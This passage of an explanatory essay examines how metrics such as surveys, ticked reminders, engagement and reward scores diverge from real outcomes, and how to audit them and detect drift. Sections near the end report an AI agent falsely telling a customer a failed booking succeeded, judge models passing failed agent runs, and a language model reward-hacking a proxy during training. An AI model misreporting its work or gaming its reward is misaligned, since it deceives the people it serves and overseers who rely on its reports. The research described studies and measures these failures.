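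Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, made several such checks at Meta. They tested a new question that asks how likely a person is to return to the platform for more posts like the one they just saw. Eight people thought aloud as they answered, and nearly all understood it as intended. The researchers then compared it with two other questions, using roughly 60,000 to 76,000 answers to each from 18 countries. Answers to the return question correlated at 0.63 with answers to "worth your time" and at 0.58 with answers about whether the video matched the viewer's interests, so the three questions overlap but aren't interchangeable.

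### How surveys go wrong

The differences between Meta's three questions also depended on the video's subject. People's intention to return followed "worth your time" more closely than interest for videos about learning, motivation and DIY (0.69 versus 0.55), but followed interest more closely for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion (0.65 versus 0.51). Two teams surveying the same people about celebrity videos would therefore get different advice if one asked about interest and the other asked whether the videos were worth the time.

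Most people don't answer surveys. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes questionnaire answers as sparse but of high quality, because they directly reflect a user's true satisfaction. This overstates their quality, partly because the people who answer differ from those who don't.

For example, suppose an app surveys 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users. Of the heavy users, 10% answer and 60% of those are satisfied. Of the light users, 2% answer and 30% of those are satisfied. In total, 66 of the 120 people who answer are satisfied, so satisfaction appears to be 55%. Researchers usually correct for this by giving more weight to answers from groups that seldom reply. If each light user's answer counts five times, the two groups have equal weight and satisfaction falls to 45%.

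Bakhshi and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method, balancing the sample by age, region, activity and time on the platform. Weighting works only if the people who reply are like the people in the same group who don't. If light users who dislike the app close every prompt, the true figure is below 45%, and the survey data can't reveal the error.

This bias also affects ranking, because companies train models on the answers. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, a Google paper, describes a large recommender that combines predicted survey answers with predicted engagement. If the model learns mainly from enthusiasts, it will recommend what they like. *USM* (2024) reports that a model that corrected for survey bias reduced users' reports of bad content by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57% on a live platform. These gains are small, but they are useful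 evidence because reports and dislikes come from people who may never have answered a survey.

Survey answers also depend on mood and timing. Meta's team showed its questions right after a video to reduce memory errors, but this meant people answered while still amused or annoyed. They also answered before they knew the consequences, as people do when they rate AI assistants. Randomly assigning people to two versions of a feed makes passing moods similar across the groups, but people still answer in the moment rather than after reflection.

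A survey score can also become a target. A team could crudely raise its average by asking only people who have just watched a video to the end. Meta's researchers avoided this by showing the prompt at random, including after videos that people had skipped.

A team may also choose its survey question by how well the answers predict something the company already wants. Bakhshi and colleagues compared their three questions partly by adding the answers to a model that predicted whether each person would watch videos again the next day. The model was right 78.0% of the time without survey answers and 83.0% with answers to the return question. The "worth your time" and interest questions didn't improve its accuracy significantly. This shows that the return question helps predict return, but it is a poor reason to prefer that question as a measure of value. Someone who hopes to break her habit can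 truthfully answer that she is "very likely" to come back. By this test, a question about regret would look useless if people often return to apps they regret using.

When Meta used predicted answers to the return question in its ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by about 0.03% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. The researchers acknowledge that next-day return and a two-week experiment don't establish longer-term value to users.

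### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Milli, Belli and Hardt inferred value from what people did instead of asking them. Engagement isn't the same as value, and it is hard to decide by hand how much a click, a like or a reply should count as evidence of value, so they looked for a way to learn this from data. They studied notifications that Twitter's software selected for each user, such as an alert that several people had liked a tweet. Their method needs a record of everything users did with each notification, in this case over three days, and an *anchor*, a single action that the researchers trust as evidence of value or of its absence.

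"From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" uses Twitter's "See less often" button as its anchor and assumes that nobody presses it on a notification she values. It doesn't use likes as the anchor, because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. The model estimates the probability that a user valued a notification, given everything she did with it.

A simplified calculation shows how one button can give meaning to all the other actions. Suppose that people value half of all notifications, and that they press the button on 4% of those they don't value and on none of those they do. If people who retweet press it only 0.2% of the time, then they must have failed to value 0.2/4, or 5%, of the tweets they retweeted. The general formula is:

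P(valued | action) = 1 − (button rate after the action) / (button rate for notifications people don't value)

On Twitter's data, this simple version broke down. People often open a notification to find out what it is before they decide to see less of that kind, so the button rate was high among the notifications they had opened. If the rate after opening were 5%, the formula would give a probability of −25%. The researchers set negative results to zero, and nearly every action ended up there. They solved this by letting the chance of pressing the button depend on whether the user had clicked or opened the notification. The results then looked much more sensible:

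| What the user did | Estimated probability that she valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicked it in the notifications tab | 65.2% |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 68.5% |
| Watched the video | 77.2% |
| Clicked a link in the tweet | 83.6% |
| Replied | 93.2% |
| Spent more than 12 seconds on the tweet | 94.8% |

The method also picked up combinations of actions that a fixed set of weights would miss. If someone opened a notification from her home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the estimate rose to 90.6%, but it was only 64.1% if the long visit followed a click in the notifications tab. This makes sense because a person already in the app may stay there for other reasons.

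The correction needed an estimate of how often people open notifications that they value. The researchers made one by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with those its algorithm had chosen, guessing that users valued none of the random ones and half of the others. If the algorithm had selected notifications for clicks, some of the extra clicks on its choices would come from tempting wording, and the method would count them as value. The researchers acknowledge this problem and call the step a heuristic.

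The anchor is the more serious weakness. Someone may press "See less often" on a notification she liked because she gets too many. Not pressing it doesn't necessarily mean approval either, since the method detects only the kinds of dissatisfaction that lead people to press it. Someone in a furious argument is unlikely to ask for fewer notifications about it, which may partly explain why replies score 93.2%. Maya wouldn't have pressed such a button on Sunday either.

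Milli and colleagues tested internal structure (whether the estimates came out in a plausible order) and left the other four kinds of evidence for later. Comparing the estimates with survey answers would be a natural next test. The method still improves on choosing weights by hand, because the team has to state openly which signal it trusts and can re-estimate everything when habits change. For example, watching a video presumably became weaker evidence of interest once Twitter started playing videos automatically.

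### Meta's interest survey for Reels

In January 2026 Meta described how it uses survey answers to rank Reels, the short videos on Facebook. In randomly chosen viewing sessions, Meta shows a single question, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. It collects thousands of answers a day, weights them to correct for who sees the question and who replies, and then converts each one to a yes or no.

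Thousands of answers are very few for a platform of this size, so Meta, like YouTube, trains a small model to predict everyone else's. Its main inputs are predictions that the ranking model already makes, such as the chance that a user will like or share a video, and it learns how these relate to stated interest. Its score is one term in the formula that decides the final order of videos, giving a modest boost to those with high predicted interest and moving down those with low predicted interest. Meta also uses the score earlier, to decide which videos to consider at all.

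Meta compared the model with the rule it had previously used to guess people's interests. *Precision* is the share of predicted matches that were real matches, *recall* is the share of real matches that the model found, and *accuracy* is the share of all predictions that were right. Taken together, Meta's percentages imply that about 39 of every 100 surveyed videos matched the viewer's interests, which makes it possible to work out approximate counts:

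| Out of 100 surveyed videos | Old rule | Model trained on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted matches | 37 | 41 |
| Predicted matches that were right | 18 | 26 |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The new model is a real improvement on the old rule, but the rule was easy to beat. Always guessing "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rule. The new model's accuracy is about ten percentage points higher than that, but more than a third of the matches it predicts are still wrong.

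Social Media Today compared the old precision with the new accuracy when it reported that "alignment with true user interests" had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%. Precision rose by about 15 points and accuracy by about 12, not by 22 or more. Both figures describe how well Meta predicts survey answers, not what share of the videos in people's feeds matches their interests. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) labelled the figures correctly and pointed out that uneven response rates could skew the results towards more engaged or opinionated users.

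Meta then tested the new ranking on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. If these are relative changes, a 40% share of high ratings would have risen to about 42%. Meta also reports better retention, but its announcement gives no figure.

These are all Meta's own figures. They are encouraging because stated interest and engagement rose together, and a company that can raise both has little reason to stop using the survey. But Meta trained the model to predict high ratings, so a rise in high ratings mostly shows that the training worked, much as thumbs-up ratings did in OpenAI's test of GPT-4o.

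Matching someone's interests is also different from benefiting them. A man who is trying to stop gambling may find that betting tips match his interests "a great deal". Maya's renovation clips matched her interests, but she regretted the hour she spent watching them, rather than any one clip. A question about single videos can't detect that regret, and a feed that matches her interests more closely might keep her up until midnight. To find out whether the new ranking benefits people, Meta would have to ask some of them the next day about the whole session and compare the answers under the old and new rankings.

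### When a metric changes what people want

Surveys help only if people's values stay independent of the metric being tested. Sometimes people adopt the metric as their goal, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls *value capture*. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a person whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. She encounters a simplified version of them, usually a number, and lets it take over her decisions. He tells of a relative who had looked forward to touring Europe with two friends. The friends wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily Fitbit step goals.

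Nguyen also draws on the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied law school rankings in the United States. Applicants used to compare schools with different missions, which made them think about what sort of lawyer they wanted to be. Once a magazine published a single ranking, most aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them. Most seemed to care about the rank itself, though some were responding sensibly to employers who cared about it.

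People can use a number without value capture if they stay in charge of it. Someone who wants to feel less stiff can aim for 8,000 steps a day, ask herself after a few months whether she feels better, and drop the target if she doesn't. Nguyen is concerned about people who stop asking whether the target helps them. They may not notice that they have stopped, because they still describe their goal as health while judging each day by the step count.

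Surrogation, in which employees mistake a measure for the strategy behind it, is much the same problem in the workplace. The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler coined the term and found in experiments that tying pay to a single measure makes surrogation worse, while tying it to several measures reduces the effect. Later experiments by Paul Black and colleagues found that managers could start to surrogate after merely being shown a measure, so a company can't prevent the problem simply by not tying bonuses to its measures. Letting managers help choose the strategy seems to reduce surrogation, perhaps because they then remember what the measure was for.

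Measuring an activity can also make it less enjoyable. In *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification* (2016), Jordan Etkin of Duke University reports six experiments in which people coloured shapes, read or walked. Measuring how much they did led them to do more, but it could reduce their enjoyment because attention to output made a pleasant activity feel like work. They also did less of it once the tracking stopped, according to *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business.

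In these experiments, an app's log would have shown a success while the participants were enjoying themselves less. But the experiments were mostly about things people do for pleasure, and tracking may work better for other activities. Live Science mentions a 2015 study in which fitness trackers made older women more active over four months. People don't take blood pressure pills for pleasure, so a reminder app has little enjoyment to spoil. A reminder to read to one's daughter, with a streak for doing it every night, is more likely to make the activity less enjoyable.

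Value capture makes the gap between a proxy and the intended outcome harder to measure. Suppose a language app shows Maya how many days in a row she has practised Spanish. She downloaded it so she could talk to her mother-in-law, but by day 200 she cares mainly about the streak, which she maintains with the easiest lesson. If the company asks whether she is glad she opened the app today, she will sincerely say yes. Her engagement and stated preference agree, yet she can hardly speak Spanish. The company would get a more useful answer if it asked for her reason when she joined and, months later, asked how that was going.

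### Platforms that people use but wish did not exist

Every measure so far concerns one person's use of a product while everyone else's stays the same. Such measures can mislead when what a person loses by not using the product depends on how many other people use it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested this in experiments that gave US college students who used TikTok and Instagram an incentive to answer truthfully. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for policymakers.

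The TikTok users were willing to pay $55 on average for four weeks of access, so by the usual standards TikTok was worth $55 to them. The researchers then asked how much the same students would need to be paid to switch TikTok off for themselves and everyone else on their campus. On average, they would instead have paid $24 for this. When the researchers included students who didn't use TikTok, the average rose to $43. The results for Instagram were similar.

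The two answers are consistent. For the average user, being the only one without TikTok is $55 worse than having it along with everyone else, and a campus without it is $24 better. Being the only one without it is therefore $79 worse than nobody having it. Asked why they used something they wished would disappear, students most often cited fear of missing out. They also mentioned entertainment, information and addiction.

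This differs from Maya's problem, because a student could think it over calmly, keep using TikTok and be right to do so. Models of impulsive users don't cover that student's case, and neither would a survey that asked whether she would miss the app. A company could even raise both its engagement figures and people's willingness to pay by making life worse for people without an account, for instance by hiding posts from them.

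The evidence comes only from students, who live close together and share much of their social life, so the effect may be weaker among adults whose friends are scattered. Some of the $24 may also reflect students wanting to help classmates they believed TikTok was harming. The average also includes students who like TikTok and would be worse off if it shut down. Still, the result is strong evidence that people can use a product heavily, and even be willing to pay for it, while preferring that it didn't exist.

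### The objection that this is paternalistic

Maya is an adult who chose to watch. A researcher who sides with her Monday self against her Sunday self is making a decision that belongs to her. People also say they feel guilty about pleasures they don't intend to give up. The objection is stronger when a company acts on predictions. If Meta's model moves a clip down without anyone asking Maya, because people like her gave similar clips low ratings, she may never see something she would have enjoyed.

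One reply is that somebody has to choose the order of the videos, and ranking them by watch time consistently favors the Maya who keeps watching over her other self. This answers the objection that only surveys involve a judgement about what is good for users, but it doesn't show that the judgement behind a survey is better.

A more practical reply is to let users second-guess themselves. Maya could set a 15-minute limit, and the app would then be carrying out her plan. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) suggests that where people haven't stated their preferences, the accounts they choose to follow can indicate what they want in the long term. If a user has provided neither stated preferences nor survey answers, a platform may reasonably extrapolate from users who have. A platform that followed this approach would let a person's own settings override any prediction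 about her.

People can consent to value capture, and many buy a step counter because they want it to push them. Nguyen accepts this and doesn't claim that value capture is always wrong. He argues that even voluntary value capture has a drawback, because goals designed to be easy to count across millions of people are unlikely to fit any one person well. He compares it to accepting a phone's licence agreement, where the user consents but has no say over the details. This is a reason to make targets easy to change or switch off, but it doesn't give anyone else the right to choose them for the user.

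Intervening in a collective trap is harder to dismiss as paternalism, since a student who wants TikTok gone from her campus can't achieve that by deleting her own account. Acting on her wish would respect her judgement, but it would also take TikTok away from classmates who want to keep it, so it calls for a vote or a law, as other shared problems do.

In their audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues warned that people might still prefer divisive or hostile posts after reflection. If so, a platform that demotes those posts can't claim to be giving these readers what they really want. It would have to justify the decision by pointing to the harm the posts do to other people.

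## Checking records against reality and tracking drift

Finding out whether someone did a task she ticked off is usually easier than finding out what she values. A team can check a sample of ticked tasks to estimate what share were not done, and repeat the check to see whether that share changes.

### Auditing a sample of ticks

To audit its ticks, a team draws a random sample of items marked done, finds out by a separate route whether each user did the task, and calculates the share of false completions. If that share is *p* and the sample contains *n* items, the 95% margin of error is about

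1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

In the reminder app, design B repeats the alert and lets users tap "done" on the lock screen. If the team samples 400 ticks per version, it should find about 21 false ones under the current design (5% ± 2 points) and 91 under design B (23% ± 4 points). Ticks are clearly less reliable under design B. The team would need four times as many ticks to halve these margins.

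This doesn't show whether design B gets people to do more tasks, because a design could produce many false ticks and still get people to do many more tasks. So the team also has to sample the reminders users left unticked. Under the current design, 43 of every 100 reminders stay unticked, and people do 6 of those tasks anyway. Under design B, 25 stay unticked, and people do 2 of those tasks.

| Result of the audit | Current design | Design B |
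|---|---|---|
| False completions among 400 ticked items | 21 (5% ± 2) | 91 (23% ± 4) |
| Tasks done among 400 unticked items | 56 (14% ± 3) | 32 (8% ± 3) |
| **Estimated tasks done per 100 reminders** | **60 ± 2** | **60 ± 3** |

The last row weights each sample by its share of all reminders. For every 100 reminders in design B, 77% of the 75 ticks are genuine and people did 8% of the 25 unticked tasks, which makes about 60 tasks done. Design B improved recording, since fewer finished tasks went unticked, but it didn't get people to do more. The margin of error on the difference between the versions is nearly four points, so the audit can't rule out a small gain or loss in tasks done, but it does rule out a gain as large as the 18-point rise in the completion rate.

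These margins assume 400 independent ticks. If the team samples ten ticks from each of 40 users, it learns less, because someone who ticks falsely once will probably do so again. With a correlation of 0.3 between ticks from the same user, design B's margin grows from four points to about eight. Sampling one tick from each of 400 people is better.

Missing answers can create more uncertainty. Suppose the team can check only 300 of design B's 400 ticks and finds 68 false ones. The false share could be anywhere from 17%, if the other 100 are all genuine, to 42%, if they are all false. A larger sample with the same response rate wouldn't narrow that range.

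### How to find out whether someone did a task

The separate route can be a sensor, a question, a second person or something that happens later as a result of the task.

| Route | Cost | Intrusion | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor, such as a pill container that logs each opening | A device for every person | Slight, if people accept the device | People open it and take nothing, or take out several doses at once |
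| Follow-up question | Very low | One more interruption | People forget, or give the answer they think is expected |
| Second person, in the room or on video | Hours of an observer's time | High, and everyone present has to consent | People behave better when watched |
| Later consequence, such as a drug in the blood | A laboratory test, or almost nothing if a record already exists | High for a blood test, low for a billing record | Other causes can produce the same result |

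Cost often determines how clinics check whether patients take their medication. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2010) noted in *Correlation between adherence rates measured by MEMS and self-reported questionnaires* that insurance didn't cover electronic pill monitors, and called self-reports the most practical choice in clinics.

A trial in rural Kenya shows how much the choice can matter. In *Adherence to home fortification with micronutrient powders in Kenyan pre-school children*, Teshome, Oriaro and colleagues (2018) gave the parents of 338 young children 30 sachets of powder to mix into food, one a day. Parents ticked a form after each dose and kept the empty sachets. The sachets came in a bottle whose cap logged every opening, but the researchers told parents only that the cap kept the powder dry and clean.

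According to the forms, 84% of children received at least 24 doses. Counting empty sachets put the figure at 86%, while the cap put it at only 61%. A parent who wants to look diligent can empty a sachet as easily as tick a box, so counting sachets may not be more objective than asking parents. The cap may have undercounted, since a parent who took out two sachets at once would be credited with one day instead of two.

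The children's haemoglobin levels were some evidence that the cap's count of openings reflected actual use. Among children whose powder contained iron, haemoglobin was 1.2 g/L higher for every ten additional openings (95% confidence interval 0.0 to 1.9). This evidence is weak, because parents who remember the powder may also feed their children better, and the researchers' placebo-controlled trial had found no effect of the iron powders on haemoglobin.

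*Measurement Tools and Utility of Hair Analysis for Screening Adherence* reports 97% agreement between caps and drug levels in the blood. Blood and urine tests are also limited, according to *Adherence to oral antineoplastic agents, an overview and meta-analysis*, because people process drugs differently and a test can't show when someone took each dose. Caps can fail if patients move their medicine elsewhere, which *Medication Adherence Measures* says they may do because the containers are bulky.

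#### Ticks and video in an operating theatre

Video allows a closer check but takes much more work. The World Health Organization introduced a surgical safety checklist in 2008 to make teams confirm points such as the patient's identity and allergies aloud. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared the ticks from 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital with video and sound recordings. On average, staff ticked 89% of the items, but the researchers observed the team completing only 47%. Even if staff ticked every item they completed, nearly half of the ticks were false.

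The researchers counted an item as complete only if someone mentioned it aloud at the right time. This is fair, since the checklist exists partly so that everyone hears the answers, but some of the "missing" checks may have been done silently, such as by a nurse reading the patient's wristband. Staff also knew about the cameras, so they may have been more careful than usual. The audit required three researchers to assess the footage and written consent from staff and patients, which few app teams could manage for 400 ticks.

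#### Correcting for an imperfect check

An error-prone check can make two versions look more alike than they are. Suppose the team asks users whether they did each task. Of those who didn't, 30% say they did, and of those who did, 5% have forgotten and say they didn't. The team would measure a false-completion share of 8% instead of 5% for the current design, and 20% instead of 23% for design B. The measured gap between the designs would be about two-thirds of the true gap.

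If the team knows the two error rates, it can recover the true figure:

true share = (measured share − 0.05) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.05)

To estimate those rates, the team could lend some users a container that logs each opening and compare the logs with those users' answers. It would then need this expensive method for only a few people.

### Follow-up questions for people with dementia

Answers are least reliable when the person answering has a poor memory. In *Caregiver-in-the-Loop AI*, Lai, Black and colleagues (2025) explored whether a language model could write better questions for people with early dementia, whose carers often can't tell whether a ticked reminder means the task was done. Two people who had cared for relatives with dementia helped design the system. They recommended questions that someone can answer by looking, such as "Is your toothbrush wet from brushing?", over questions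 that depend on memory, such as "Did you brush your teeth?"

The researchers took 64 old reminders from two patient-carer pairs who had used a reminder system at home. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a follow-up question for each reminder, once with background about the pair's routines and once without. It then wrote three answers to each question, one suggesting that the person had done the task, one suggesting that they hadn't, and one unclear, and rated how urgently each answer needed a carer's attention.

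GPT-4's ratings matched the researchers' criteria in 376 of 384 cases, or 98%. This is weak evidence that the system could detect a false completion, because no patient used it and GPT-4 wrote the answers it rated. A real patient might look at the wrong plate, or say "yes" to end the conversation. For safety, the researchers also excluded medication reminders, where a false completion could do the most harm.

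The quality of the questions is more informative. Even with background information, only 78% of the questions for one pair and 68% for the other were about whether the person had done the task. For a reminder to collect someone from the station, GPT-4 generated a question about whether the car was ready. After the researchers added examples of improved questions, it generated one about whether that person was "with you now", which is a good check of whether the task was done.

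The researchers revised the three lowest-scoring questions in each set in this way, and the scores rose by an average of four points out of 12. Some of that rise is probably due to chance, because they had picked the questions with the lowest scores. The scoring also rewarded friendliness and clarity, so "Did you enjoy your brunch?" scored 11 even though it assumes the person ate.

Lai and colleagues also ask whether the system would reduce carers' work or just replace some of it with the task of reviewing questions. For an ordinary reminder app, their most useful finding is the carers' advice to ask about something the user can see. "How many pills are left in your morning pillbox?" is harder to answer automatically than "Did you take your pill?"

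### Automated judges that pass failed work

When an AI agent does the task, developers often have another language model read the log and decide whether the agent succeeded. This is cheap enough to do for every task, but the judging model can accept the agent's false account of its work. In one case, a booking system rejected a payment, the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded, and the judge marked the task as a success.

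Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, measured how often this happens in simulated customer-service tasks. A program can check the final state of the database in these tasks, so they knew the true result of each run. They compared a judge that used general marking instructions with one whose instructions they had repeatedly revised by showing a model its mistakes and the correct results. They also tried adding four marked examples to the general instructions.

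| Judge | Passed, of 10 successful runs | Passed, of 52 failed runs | Share of its passes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 2 | 9 | 82% |
| General instructions with four examples | 3 | 17 | 85% |
| Revised instructions | 2 | 6 | 75% |

The *false-pass rate* is the share of failed runs that a judge passes. It fell from 17% with general instructions to 12% with revised ones. That is a drop of a third, from nine runs to six, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as over-crediting failures about half as often. The two judges differed on only three runs, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.248). On a second benchmark, of online shopping, the judge with revised instructions passed 22 of 47 failures and the one with general instructions passed 23.

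They argue that the false-pass rate matters more than overall agreement, because a false pass can lead to the release of a broken agent, while a false fail only leads to another attempt. But failures were so common that most passes can be wrong even with a 12% false-pass rate, as the last column shows. An auditor needs that column to judge how far to trust a "done".

Comparing only the totals would not have revealed the problem either. The judge with general instructions passed 11 of the 62 runs and the agent had succeeded in 10, so the judge would have seemed nearly perfect.

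The experiment used one small model, with 7 billion parameters, as both agent and judge. Current leading models may judge much better, but a team can check this only by having them judge runs whose results it already knows.

### Two ways to measure drift

Since an audit goes out of date, a team also has to watch for drift. The two measures in *Better Call Reward*, mentioned earlier, are meant for this. The *rolling correlation* between the proxy and the true outcome covers the most recent results, in this case a window of 128. The *regret gap* puts their rises since the start into one number:

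regret gap = rise in proxy − *α* × rise in true outcome

The constant *α* converts the outcome into the proxy's units. The researchers estimate it from the first tenth of training, when they assume the outcome and proxy still move together. In the reminder app, design A raised ticks and completed tasks by the same amount, so *α* could be 1. Design A's regret gap would then be 0, and design B's would be 18 because B's extra ticks came with no extra completed tasks.

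The researchers tried both measures on Qwen3-8B, an open language model, while training it on yes-or-no legal questions. They deliberately rewarded only citations, legal jargon and length. Its average answer grew from 107 words to 193, and the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 50% to 7%. It mostly stopped giving a "yes" or "no". The model was instructed to put its answer at the end, and its text often reached the length limit first, so it may have run out of space rather than avoided a definite answer.

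The rolling correlation ended at −0.020 and the regret gap at 1.097. Both are consistent with a proxy unrelated to correctness, but neither is a convincing warning of drift. The correlation stayed near zero through much of the run, so it mainly shows that the proxy was poor, not that it got worse.

The regret gap also did not reflect most of the damage. The researchers scored a correct answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and no answer as 0. The average fell only from about 0.10 before training to 0.04 after, because the model had replaced both right and wrong answers with no answer. The gap therefore grew almost entirely because the proxy rose, and it would have looked much the same if the model had only become wordier.

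The proxy and accuracy also didn't move together at the start, although the estimate of *α* assumes they do. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy rose while accuracy on a smaller set of questions fell from 50% to 33%. A team that calibrates *α* during a decline treats the decline as normal, so it should estimate *α* from an audited period in which the proxy tracked the real outcome.

#### The need for trusted outcomes

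Both measures require a steady supply of trusted outcomes, which an app team can get only from its audits because it lacks the answer key the legal researchers had. With 128 audited items and no real correlation, chance alone would often produce a measured correlation anywhere between −0.17 and 0.17. A smaller window would make the measurement noisier, and a larger one would take longer to show a change.

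The check also has to be independent of the proxy. The researchers built another score to detect answers that merely looked lawyerly, but it depended mostly on length, which the training rewarded. The score rose to 0.98 out of 1 and stopped distinguishing good answers from bad. A citation format check was no more useful, because it passed all 12 case names it found in one set of the trained model's answers, including some that looked like garbled versions of real cases.

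#### When the correlation falls for no bad reason

As with the top 1% of designs in the earlier model, the correlation can also fall just because the proxy's range has narrowed. If the standard deviation of the proxy shrinks to a fraction *u* of its former size and nothing else changes, a correlation *r* becomes

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Suppose users' completion rates correlate at 0.7 with the number of pills they take. A change to the app then helps the most forgetful users, which halves the spread of completion rates. The correlation falls to 0.44, although a given completion rate still implies the same number of pills. A team that treated the lower correlation as a warning sign might withdraw a good change.

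The correlation can also stay the same when the record gets much worse. If a new button adds 14 false ticks per hundred reminders for every user, neither the ranking of users nor the correlation changes. Tracking the false-completion share avoids both problems. The team can also plot pills taken against completion rate and check whether the line has moved, since a narrower range of completion rates can lower the correlation but doesn't shift the line.

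### What training dashboards leave out

Developers who train a language model usually watch the training loss, the reward and the model's distance from its original version. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, argues that these curves can't reveal reward hacking, which is when a model raises its reward without doing what the developers wanted. None of the curves measures the true outcome. The reward rises during reward hacking as it does during successful training, and the loss and distance can stay within their usual ranges.

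The argument is sound for those three curves, and the reward-model experiments described earlier support it, because the proxy score kept rising after the gold score began to fall. But developers can notice trouble without knowing whether each answer is correct. In the legal experiment, the average answer grew to the length limit, and counting the answers without a "yes" or "no" would have revealed the collapse. Such counts are easy to make, but they detect only the failures that someone thought to count.

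Bajaj also classified 36 publicly documented failures of deployed systems and judged that 19 had set off no alert. People found those 19 through audits, reviews or complaints. Publicly documented failures are an unrepresentative sample, so this doesn't show how common silent failures are in general.

### When to raise an alarm

None of these works validates a threshold at which a team should stop optimising a proxy.

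| Threshold | Basis | Evidence for it as an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 false completions in a sample of 400, when 21 is normal | Sampling theory | The false-alarm rate is calculable, but not whether the change does harm |
| 80% of doses taken | Custom in medication research | None given, and Teshome and colleagues call it arbitrary |
| Rolling correlation near zero | One training run in *Better Call Reward* | No cut-off tested |
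| Regret gap above zero | The same run | No cut-off tested |
| 1, 5, 20 or 100 failures per 1,000 requests, weighted by severity and depending on the risk | Bajaj's reading of regulations and practice | None, only an illustration |

That illustration also wrongly puts a credit system with five weighted failures in 100,000 requests at 50% of its limit of one per 1,000. The paper's own formula gives 5%.

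A team can choose how often it gets false alarms by setting the threshold for an investigation. If the false-completion share stays at 5%, a sample of 400 will contain 30 or more false completions about 3% of the time, so a team that audits monthly with a threshold of 30 should expect a false alarm in roughly one year out of three. Raising the threshold to 35 makes false alarms rare, but the team would then catch a rise from 5% to 8% only about one time in three, instead of two in three. The better threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. An unnecessary investigation wastes a few days, while a missed rise could mean that more people go without their heart medicine while the app records that they took it.

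## Testing a proxy with experiments

An audit can establish whether users really did the tasks they ticked off, but many outcomes, such as whether people still use an app after half a year, take months to appear. Teams therefore look for an early measurement that predicts the later outcome. They often choose one by comparing users, which can lead to exactly the wrong conclusion.

Suppose the reminder app's analyst finds this pattern in her data (all the figures are invented):

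| Completion rate | Users who still have the app six months later |
|---|---|
| About 50% | 44% |
| About 70% | 52% |
| About 90% | 60% |

Every ten extra points of completion go with four extra points of *retention*, the share of users who stay. She then looks up five past experiments:

| Change tested | Effect on completion rate | Effect on six-month retention |
|---|---|---|
| Alert repeats every five minutes | +12 points | −2.0 points |
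| One-tap "done" button on the lock screen | +9 points | −1.0 point |
| Daily streak | +5 points | −0.5 points |
| Quieter alert sound | −3 points | +0.5 points |
| No alerts during meetings | −6 points | +1.5 points |

The people who complete the most reminders stay longest, yet every change that raised completion made people more likely to leave. Across the five experiments, the correlation between the effect on completion and the effect on retention is −0.98. Both tables can be right if a settled routine makes people both complete reminders and stay, and a repeating alert doesn't create that routine. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of problem a causal failure.

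The analyst needs the second table to choose between designs, because it compares *treatment effects*, the differences a change makes in a randomised experiment. The first table compares people who differ in many other ways.

Companies do use comparisons of the first kind. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that people returned to a recommender system sooner after longer sessions. The median difference between sessions above and below 20 minutes was about 2.7 hours. The paper uses this to argue that deeper use leads to longer sessions, which lead to retention, though it acknowledges that the results are observational. Someone with a free week would have longer sessions and come back sooner whatever the software showed her.

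Statistical adjustment doesn't reliably solve this. *Evaluating for the Long Term*, a 2026 workshop report by Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, cites a 21-month advertising experiment on Pandora, a music service. Researchers compared observational estimates with the experimental result. Even estimates that controlled for many variables were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

### Surrogates and the surrogate paradox

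Medical researchers faced this problem long before software companies did. A *surrogate* is a quick measure that stands in for a slower outcome in an experiment. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for a valid one:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once we know a person's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they got should not help us predict their outcome any better. For example, among users who complete 80% of their reminders, those with the repeating alert should be as likely to stay as those without it.

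*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that this involves two restrictions. First, the whole effect of the treatment must pass through the surrogate. This fails if the alert also irritates people into leaving. Second, no unobserved cause may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. This fails if an unobserved settled routine influences both.

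When the condition fails, a treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome, even though people with better surrogate values generally do better. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) of the late 1980s. People with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress those beats. The trial randomised only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already reduced. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. The drugs could trigger fatal heart rhythms, a risk that doctors could not detect by counting the suppressed beats.

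#### The surrogate index

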